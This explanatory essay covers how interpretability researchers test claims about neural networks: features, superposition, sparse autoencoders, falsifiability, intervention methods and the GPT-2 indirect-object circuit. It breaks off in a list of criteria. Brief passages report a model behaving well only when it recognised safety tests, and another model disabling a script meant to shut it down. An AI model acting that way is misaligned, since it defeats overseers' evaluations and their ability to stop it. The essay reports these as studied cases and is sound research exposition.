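# Verifying claimed discoveries in neural network interpretability

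## What do interpretability researchers claim to discover?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, and interpretability is the field that tries to explain what those numbers do. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, but they do not write the rules it uses to, for example, tell a dog from a car. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the most ambitious branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse engineering. Researchers in this branch try to recover the concepts and algorithms inside a trained network, if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode. They mostly publish claims about particular parts of particular networks, for instance that one neuron detects curves, or that about a hundred neurons make verbs agree with their subjects.

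### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a hallway lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Three neurons are enough to compute this from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down:

- A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Output = ReLU(A − 2B)

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative total with zero. The fixed numbers (here the 1s, the −1 and the −2) are called weights. A and B form one layer, a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and the output neuron forms the next. An activation is the number a neuron produces on a given input, so activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

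| Switches up | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One (either) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to explain from the table. A counts the switches that are up, B is active only when both are, and the weight of −2 lets B cancel A in that case. Real networks use the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

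### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. A feature can also be represented by a combination of neurons. In the lamp network, neither A nor B alone indicates "exactly one switch is up", but the combination A − 2B does. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction, because a layer's activations can be drawn as a point in space and the combination as an arrow in that space.

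A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for detecting cars in InceptionV1. A neuron in the network's middle-to-late layers responds to cars, and it receives input from window detectors for the upper part of its patch of the image and from wheel detectors for the lower part.

Many neurons cannot be described this way. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent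 any of 25 relations.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small artificial networks. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of activations, h = Wx, then reconstructs the features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and only two activations, a network whose features are active most of the time keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When features are rarely active, storing more of them lowers the total penalty, even though it introduces some errors.

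Five features can fit in two dimensions, where only two could be kept fully separate. Suppose five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and feature 1 is active at strength 1. The reading is 1 along direction 1, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the readings along their own directions are 0.19 each, while the reading along direction 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, although it was absent. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference, and a network can tolerate it only if the features that share neurons seldom occur together.

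Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly in A and gives three words equal probability otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for A or B, the network gives two words equal probability in every situation, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Evidence against superposition in a network would therefore not by itself show that each of its neurons has a single meaning.

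When neurons mix features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The approximation is x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where x is now the list of activations, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises bad reconstructions and large values of fᵢ(x), and the second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

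### Claims in order of strength

The weakest claim in common use is that *this neuron responds to X*. Strong activation without X would contradict it, and so would a lack of activation when X is present. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors for both. They drew artificial curves, straight lines and sharp corners, and they rotated images until one detector stopped activating and the detector for the next orientation started. They concede that they may have missed a rare second trigger. Whether the claim holds can also depend on how strongly the neuron or feature is active. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but above an activation of 5 the share is 98%. A researcher who says the feature "responds to Arabic script" and means only the strong activations therefore has to specify a threshold.

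*This direction represents X* is a stronger claim, at least if "represents" implies that the network uses the information. An SAE learns only from activations, so its dictionary could record patterns in the training text that the network does not use, as Bricken and colleagues point out. If removing the direction's contribution left the output unchanged, or changed it in ways unrelated to X, that would contradict the claim. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution (an ablation), the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also checked that the feature was not just a single neuron. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was a small part of that mixture.

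The claim that *this circuit performs task T* is about connections as well as parts. It fails if the network can still do the task with the circuit disabled, or if the circuit can't do the task with the rest of the network disabled. Olah and colleagues propose a stricter test: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. Recent claims of this type concern language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 100 neurons suffice to control subject-verb agreement. They also describe a circuit that identifies a city's state and then that state's capital, and they can change the answer by intervening on the neurons for one of those steps.

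The claim that *the network runs algorithm A* covers untried inputs and steps that the output does not reveal. It is false if the network and the algorithm produce different outputs on even one input, but matching outputs on every input would not establish it, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, a network can also compute the lamp rule with C = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), D = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and output C + D. This network compares the switches, while the earlier one counts them, yet their outputs match in all four cases. Their activations differ. With both switches up, C and D are both 0, while in the earlier network A is 2 and B is 1. Someone who claims that a network runs a particular algorithm therefore has to find the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the activations and show that later parts of the network depend on them.

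The broadest claim is that *most of the network is readable*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Because the claim is about most neurons, a few chosen examples can neither establish nor refute it. Refuting it would take a random sample of neurons in which more than half of the descriptions fail, by a standard the researchers fixed beforehand. The result would depend heavily on that standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

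### Why visible weights do not settle the matter

These claims are in dispute even though researchers can read every weight and record every activation, because nobody wrote down an intended program to compare them with. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides reverse engineering into two steps: correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them. A mistake in the first step makes the second unreliable. In the lamp network, for example, the weight of −2 means "both switches up counts against a lit lamp" only if B detects that both switches are up. There is also no agreed score for detecting such a mistake. A machine-learning engineer can usually tell whether a method works from its error on new data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a comparable number for their dictionaries, found nothing satisfactory, and relied on several imperfect signs,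 including whether the features looked interpretable to a person.

Several explanations can also fit the same examples. Suppose a researcher records the lamp network only when at most one switch is up. B never activates, and "the lamp is lit if any switch is up" fits all the data. The missing case is easy to find in this network, but nobody can test a network on every possible photograph or paragraph. Hindustan Times reported that Cammarata interprets the cat and car neuron as a detector of pointed shapes instead. Choosing between the two interpretations requires images for which they predict different activations, such as images of a pointed object that is neither a cat nor a car.

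Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the features for their detailed studies, including the Arabic script feature, because these were easier to analyse. This is a fair way to show that such features exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. They examine the typical feature separately.

### An early case for falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized this kind of selection in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where they argued more broadly that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition and too rarely stated what result would prove them wrong. They warned that looking through pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test that confirms what the researcher already believed. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered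 to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network, and they looked convincing because people also notice edges.

Their other case concerns single neurons. In 2017 Radford and colleagues identified a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos caution that ablating a neuron after training shows what happens to a network that developed with it, but is weak evidence about whether a network needs to develop such a neuron at all. To test this, they had trained image networks with a penalty on class selectivity,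 the tendency of a neuron to respond much more to some categories of image than to others. The networks performed about as well, and in some cases better. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should attend more to patterns spread across many neurons, which is close to the opposite of what Cammarata now recommends.

In the most practical part of their paper, they revise one hypothesis until an experiment could refute it. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network). No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The next version predicts that if feature selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. That is testable but weak, because some would probably turn up by chance, and finding them does not show that they do anything. A better version predicts that ablating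 selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

The strong version of the claim predicts how large an effect should be, and a rival hypothesis makes a different prediction. If single neurons represent curves, ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, with larger reductions for more selective neurons. If the feature is instead spread over many neurons, removing the corresponding direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

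## What would count as understanding a neural network?

Leavitt and Morcos asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, but researchers who accept that demand can still disagree about how much a hypothesis explains once it has survived. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour or reach some practical goal. This definition doesn't specify what a researcher should be able to predict, or which goals count. In practice, researchers use at least four standards, and an explanation can meet one and fail another: predicting outputs on new inputs, predicting the effect of changes to the internals, rewriting the network as a readable program, and using the knowledge for an engineering purpose.

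### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The simplest standard is correctly predicting what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried yet. People can apply it without agreeing on what a feature or a circuit is, and anyone can check a prediction by running the network.

A lookup table can meet this standard without explaining anything. For the hallway lamp, a list of the four switch positions and their outputs predicts every case but leaves out neurons A and B. Nobody could write such a table for a large network, but a second copy of the network would predict its outputs just as well without adding to anyone's understanding. A good explanation can also fail the standard. Olah and colleagues may be entirely right about curve detectors, but nobody could use their account alone to predict which label InceptionV1 will give a photograph.

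Predicting a network's behaviour may not even require access to its internals. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes. They had AI agents predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The result is limited to the tools and agents tested, and better tools might help, but it means that a high score on such a test is weak evidence of knowledge about a network's internals.

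It also matters whether a person or an AI makes the prediction. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants on tasks such as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations. In one design, the first half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the second half answers questions using only that list. People can inspect the list and test the answers. But the assistant is itself a neural network, so it could pass the prediction test while its users learned little. The essay therefore suggests training the assistant partly on how well people perform with its help.

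### Predicting the effect of changes to the internals

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability. By this standard, someone who understands a network can predict the effect of changing an activation or a weight. The lookup table fails this standard because it has no row for "both switches up, B disabled".

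Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a hierarchy of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain what researchers gain by intervening on a network rather than only observing it. Observing activations shows only that a component's activity is correlated with a behaviour. Intervening supports a claim about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour, such as the average probability of a token, over a particular set of prompts. Stronger claims require further data or assumptions.

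An intervention can produce exactly the predicted result and still support a false explanation. For example, a network might have one input, x, which is 0 or 1, and three neurons. The first two neurons copy x, the third is always 0, and the output is the first neuron plus twice the third. The output always equals x, and only the first neuron contributes to it. A researcher might believe that the network stores x in a direction that combines the second and third neurons equally. To test this, they record a run with x = 1 and copy the activation along that direction into a run with x = 0. This sets the second and third neurons to ½ each, and the output becomes 2 × ½ = 1, as the researcher predicted. But the output changed only because the intervention activated the third neuron, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

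Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways like this one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed. Wu and colleagues defended the method, replying in part that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the matter resolved once each side specifies what it wants from an explanation. That seems right but incomplete. In the three-neuron example, the direction is enough for anyone who only needs to control the output, but it is the wrong explanation of how the network normally produces that output.

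The opposite error occurs when a network compensates for damage. If later parts take over after an ablation, the output may barely change even though the removed part normally matters, and a correct claim will fail the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) lists this self-repair among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering a network.

### Rewriting the network as a program

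A more demanding standard requires a readable program that does what the network does, step by step. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had no agreed way to judge such a program, and proposed a set of axioms.

Palumbo and colleagues use the example of a network that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. A formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" consists of clauses with two terms each, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. This formula is true when x₀ is true and x₁ and x₂ are false. They generated two million formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, and used 60% for training. Half of the two million could be made true. The network was a two-layer transformer. Transformers, the design behind most language models,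 let each position in a text use information from earlier positions. The network answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

In the first layer, the position of the second term in each clause reads mainly from itself and the term before it, which is enough to assemble the clause. In the second layer, the position that produces the answer reads mostly from those second-term positions. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into clauses and the second tries out the possible assignments, which number only 32 for five variables. The reading patterns were not enough to explain the second layer, so the researchers used software to fit decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to what that layer computes.

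The axioms compare a program with a network using two translators. One turns activations into symbols, such as "x₀ or x₁", and the other turns symbols back into activations. Researchers split the program and the network into the same number of steps. Each axiom requires a match on inputs from a specified distribution, with an error rate of at most some small ε. Here the two steps are the two layers, and the axioms are as follows.

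| Axiom | What has to match | Example from the 2-SAT network |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the start, and the network's translated activations at the same point | The program parses the formula and evaluates its own clauses, and the result matches the second layer |
| Component equivalence | One step of the program and one step of the network, starting from the network's own activations | The program evaluates the clauses it reads from the first layer, and the result matches the second layer |
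| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program takes over all steps up to some point | The program's parser replaces the first layer, and the network gives the same answer |
| Component replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program takes over a single step | The program's evaluator replaces only the second layer, and the answer is the same |

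The prefix axioms matter because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps goes wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step passes at 99%, but the program as a whole can be wrong on 10%. A well-known earlier analysis by Nanda and others studied a small network that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). According to Palumbo and colleagues, that analysis includes evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

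Checking the axioms takes little work, since researchers only have to run the test formulas and count the mismatches. They don't need to know which formulas are satisfiable, because they compare the program with the network rather than with the correct answers. The internal comparisons are essential because any correct method for 2-SAT would match nearly all of the network's final answers.

Palumbo and colleagues describe their four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A copy of the network, with translators that change nothing, satisfies all four without error. Their definition excludes the copy only because it also requires the program to be readable, and they leave the analyst to judge readability. The axioms also allow a small error rate, so if a network reacted in a special way to one formula in a million, a program that omitted this reaction could still pass at ε = 0.001.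 The definition also excludes some worthwhile explanations. The car circuit in InceptionV1 could not qualify because it covers only one behaviour, and Palumbo and colleagues set such partial analyses aside.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal opinion. He admits that "full understanding" has no fully precise definition, but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can test whether performance drops when they replace a network's activations with those implied by a written explanation, or when they remove everything outside a circuit. Gao says the strongest metrics of this kind currently give every existing technique a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. He still sees progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved over two dozen attention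 heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions), each with 64 channels. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new networks to be easier to interpret. Even in those networks, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits.

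A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal is attainable. AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimation, which derive a network's behaviour from its weights by calculation, are partly attempts to supply such arguments.

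### Using the knowledge for an engineering goal

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim in 2025. The team wrote that progress had been disappointing and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. They now recommend choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models, and trying the simplest methods first. They would also judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on such tasks.

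Nanda and colleagues' main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers derived a direction associated with this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that the researchers obtained this valuable result even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

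The same case shows how a tool could be useful even if the explanation of how it works is false. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify that such an intervention suppresses recognition of the test and does not produce the behaviour as a side effect. If the subtraction had made the model more careless, the rate might also have risen. The auditors would still have learned that the model can misbehave, but their explanation for the earlier 0% would be wrong. Nanda and colleagues also describe a hypothetical tool that passes its test and then fails in use. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

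An explanation can meet this standard without examining the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they edited the prompt to make clear that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. This explained the behaviour well enough to fix it. The team accepts that much of what it now recommends is not mechanistic interpretability.

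Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it enables outside the field. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that it has already produced such results. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method for explaining image networks to find a classifier that was state of the art at the time.

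An explanation can be correct and still fail an engineering standard because it has no use yet. One commenter on the DeepMind essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they think the field does too much of it, because researchers enjoy it most. They also define tasks broadly, so a falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation can serve as a proxy task if understanding the phenomenon would help with the larger goal. Read this way, the pragmatic position includes the two prediction standards and adds a requirement that the predictions be about something important.

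Gao objects that a fix made without understanding may not last. He compares working this way to repairing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs again. Such a repair may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects to how research is selected. Methods for looking inside a network have extra overhead, but reviewers compare them with methods that don't look inside, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This seems a fair warning about a field that rewards only scores. It is a weaker argument against comparisons with simpler methods, because several elaborate techniques have lost such comparisons and their developers needed to know that.

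### When thousands of explanations pass

All four standards allow more than one explanation to pass. Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained a small network, with two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, on XOR, the rule that the hallway lamp follows. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common approaches. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran each circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then searched for interpretations of these circuits that treated each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and stayed consistent with the activations from layer to layer. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

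In the second approach, a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. They tested each placement of the gates causally, by changing a neuron's activation to its value from another input and checking that the network's output matched the algorithm's output after the same change. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two approaches were incompatible, because they either named different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different neurons.

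Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each of the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The counts for the first approach are too low, because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

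Some of this ambiguity comes from a lenient test. Suppose a single network combines the neurons that count the switches, A and B, with the ones that compare them, C and D. Its output is ReLU(½A − B + ½C + ½D), and the lamp is lit if the output is above ¼. A and B alone give the right answer in all four cases, and so do C and D alone, so one researcher could report that the network counts and another that it compares. Ablation would show that both are wrong about the whole network, because when only switch 1 is up, disabling either A or C alone leaves the lamp lit. A test that also examined the neurons outside the circuit would rule out both reports in favour of an account with all four neurons.

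Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests of this type, which require researchers to justify leaving a component out. They do not show that such tests would leave only one explanation, and in their experiments, preferring the simplest candidate still left more than one.

No one knows whether the counts would be as large in a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell until there were about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is limited evidence about larger models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

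### Does there have to be one true explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, there is a fact about how well an explanation fits a network, but more than one explanation could still fit. The network with four lamp neurons contains both a counting algorithm and a comparing algorithm, and a complete account would include both.

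Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation of a network may be unattainable, and draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations because they give identical predictions despite positing different underlying quantities. Two explanations of a network could likewise give the same predictions for every input and every change to the internals. No experiment on the network could then distinguish them, and a researcher could use whichever was more convenient. Explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions, such as what a single neuron does and how the whole algorithm works.

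Most of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted passed the same limited tests, but nobody has shown that they would agree on all others. Where two explanations imply different results for some input or ablation, at most one of them can be right about that case. Researchers therefore need to specify which inputs and changes an explanation covers and look for rivals that differ within that range, but they don't need to prove that the explanation is unique. Looking for rivals matters most when they have opposite practical implications. For example, "the model behaves well" and "the model behaves well when it recognises a test" could both fit every answer in a safety evaluation, and the developer needs to know which is true before releasing the model.

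## How do interventions inside a network test an explanation?

Two explanations can make the same predictions for every ordinary input but different predictions about what happens when someone changes an activation. Researchers use four main kinds of intervention to tell such explanations apart. Ablation and activation patching test whether a part of a network matters to its output, while causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test claims about what the part computes. The hallway lamp network, with A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output ReLU(A − 2B), is small enough to try all four by hand.

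### Does the part matter?

Ablation replaces a part's activation with a value that should carry no information about the current input, and leaves the rest of the network running. If the output stays the same, that counts against the claim that the network needs this part. The replacement can be zero, random noise, the part's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation). Three of these have the following effects on the lamp network when they replace B:

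| Value of B | Output, no switch up | Output, one switch up | Output, both up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the four cases, ¼ | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
| Value from a run with both switches up, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every version of the intervention shows that B matters, but the versions cause errors in different cases. Setting B to 0 wrongly lights the lamp when both switches are up, while setting it to 1 keeps the lamp dark when only one is up.

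Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output in a large network, because later parts may rely on the usual output as a constant. Removing that constant can damage behaviour unrelated to the claim. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the chosen inputs and remove only what varies, so the inputs must vary in the respects that matter to the claim.

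Activation patching is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation from this prompt, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark's location. If it still outputs "Rome", the claim that this component alone determines the output is wrong for this pair of prompts, unless another part of the model compensated for the change. The choice of inputs matters. In the lamp network, copying B from a run with one switch up into a run with none up changes nothing because B is 0 in both, so this pair wrongly makes B look irrelevant.

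Researchers can patch a component's output everywhere it goes (node patching) or only where one particular later component receives it (edge patching). When an explanation names connections between components, node patching doesn't test its predictions about each connection separately.

### What does the part compute?

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test explanations that assign a role to each part of a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the method as replacing activations with randomly chosen ones that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right. For example, if a part supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 10 with its activation on 4 should not change the output.

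Suppose someone claims that A in the lamp network detects whether any switch is up. A is 1 with one switch up and 2 with both, so the claim implies that these values are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 in a run with both switches up leaves the output at 0, but setting A to 2 in a run with one switch up raises the output from 1 to 2. The claim therefore holds only if the researcher cares about whether the lamp is lit and not about the exact output.

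Causal scrubbing can refute an explanation that omits a difference the network uses. It cannot detect needless detail, because an explanation that treated every input as unique would leave nothing to swap. The full procedure also treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical.

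Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2020. Researchers write down an algorithm with intermediate variables and claim that each variable corresponds to some part of the network. They choose two inputs, a base and a source. They run both the algorithm and the network on the base input, but set one variable and the corresponding part of the network to the values they take on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

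For the lamp, the algorithm might count the switches that are up and light the lamp if the count is exactly one. Neuron A equals this count on every input, but swapping A's value does not always have the same effect as swapping the count. Suppose the base has one switch up and the source has both. After the swap, the algorithm's count is 2 and its lamp goes dark, while the network has A = 2 and B = 0 and its lamp stays lit. The network and the algorithm agree in 11 of the 16 combinations of base and source, or 69%. If the researcher swaps A and B together, they agree in all 16, because the output depends on the count through both neurons.

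A variable may also correspond to a direction rather than to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), another method from Geiger and colleagues, finds such a direction by adjusting it until swaps along it change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The search therefore optimises the same result that researchers later cite as evidence. The disputes over subspace patching and complicated mappings are largely about how much this weakens the evidence.

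### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the best-studied circuit in a language model by examining how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. To get it, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using both orders of the names.

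They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

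GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that mattered by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on, until they had 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

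| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
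| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and direct the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Read "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

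Wang and colleagues also tested several of these roles individually. To check whether the name movers copy names in general, they calculated from the weights what each head would output if it read a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on the repeated name or its position. The researchers separated these possibilities by patching in activations from prompts where the name, the position or both were different. Let P be 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Let T be 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, with an average error of 7% of the normal value, so both kinds of information matter but position matters more. This result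 is stronger evidence than a drop in performance because it shows how much each kind of information contributes.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and measured the average logit difference that remained. Write F(C) for this value and F(M) for the full model's. For a set of heads K, C∖K means the circuit without K, and M∖K the model without K. They set three criteria:

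- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
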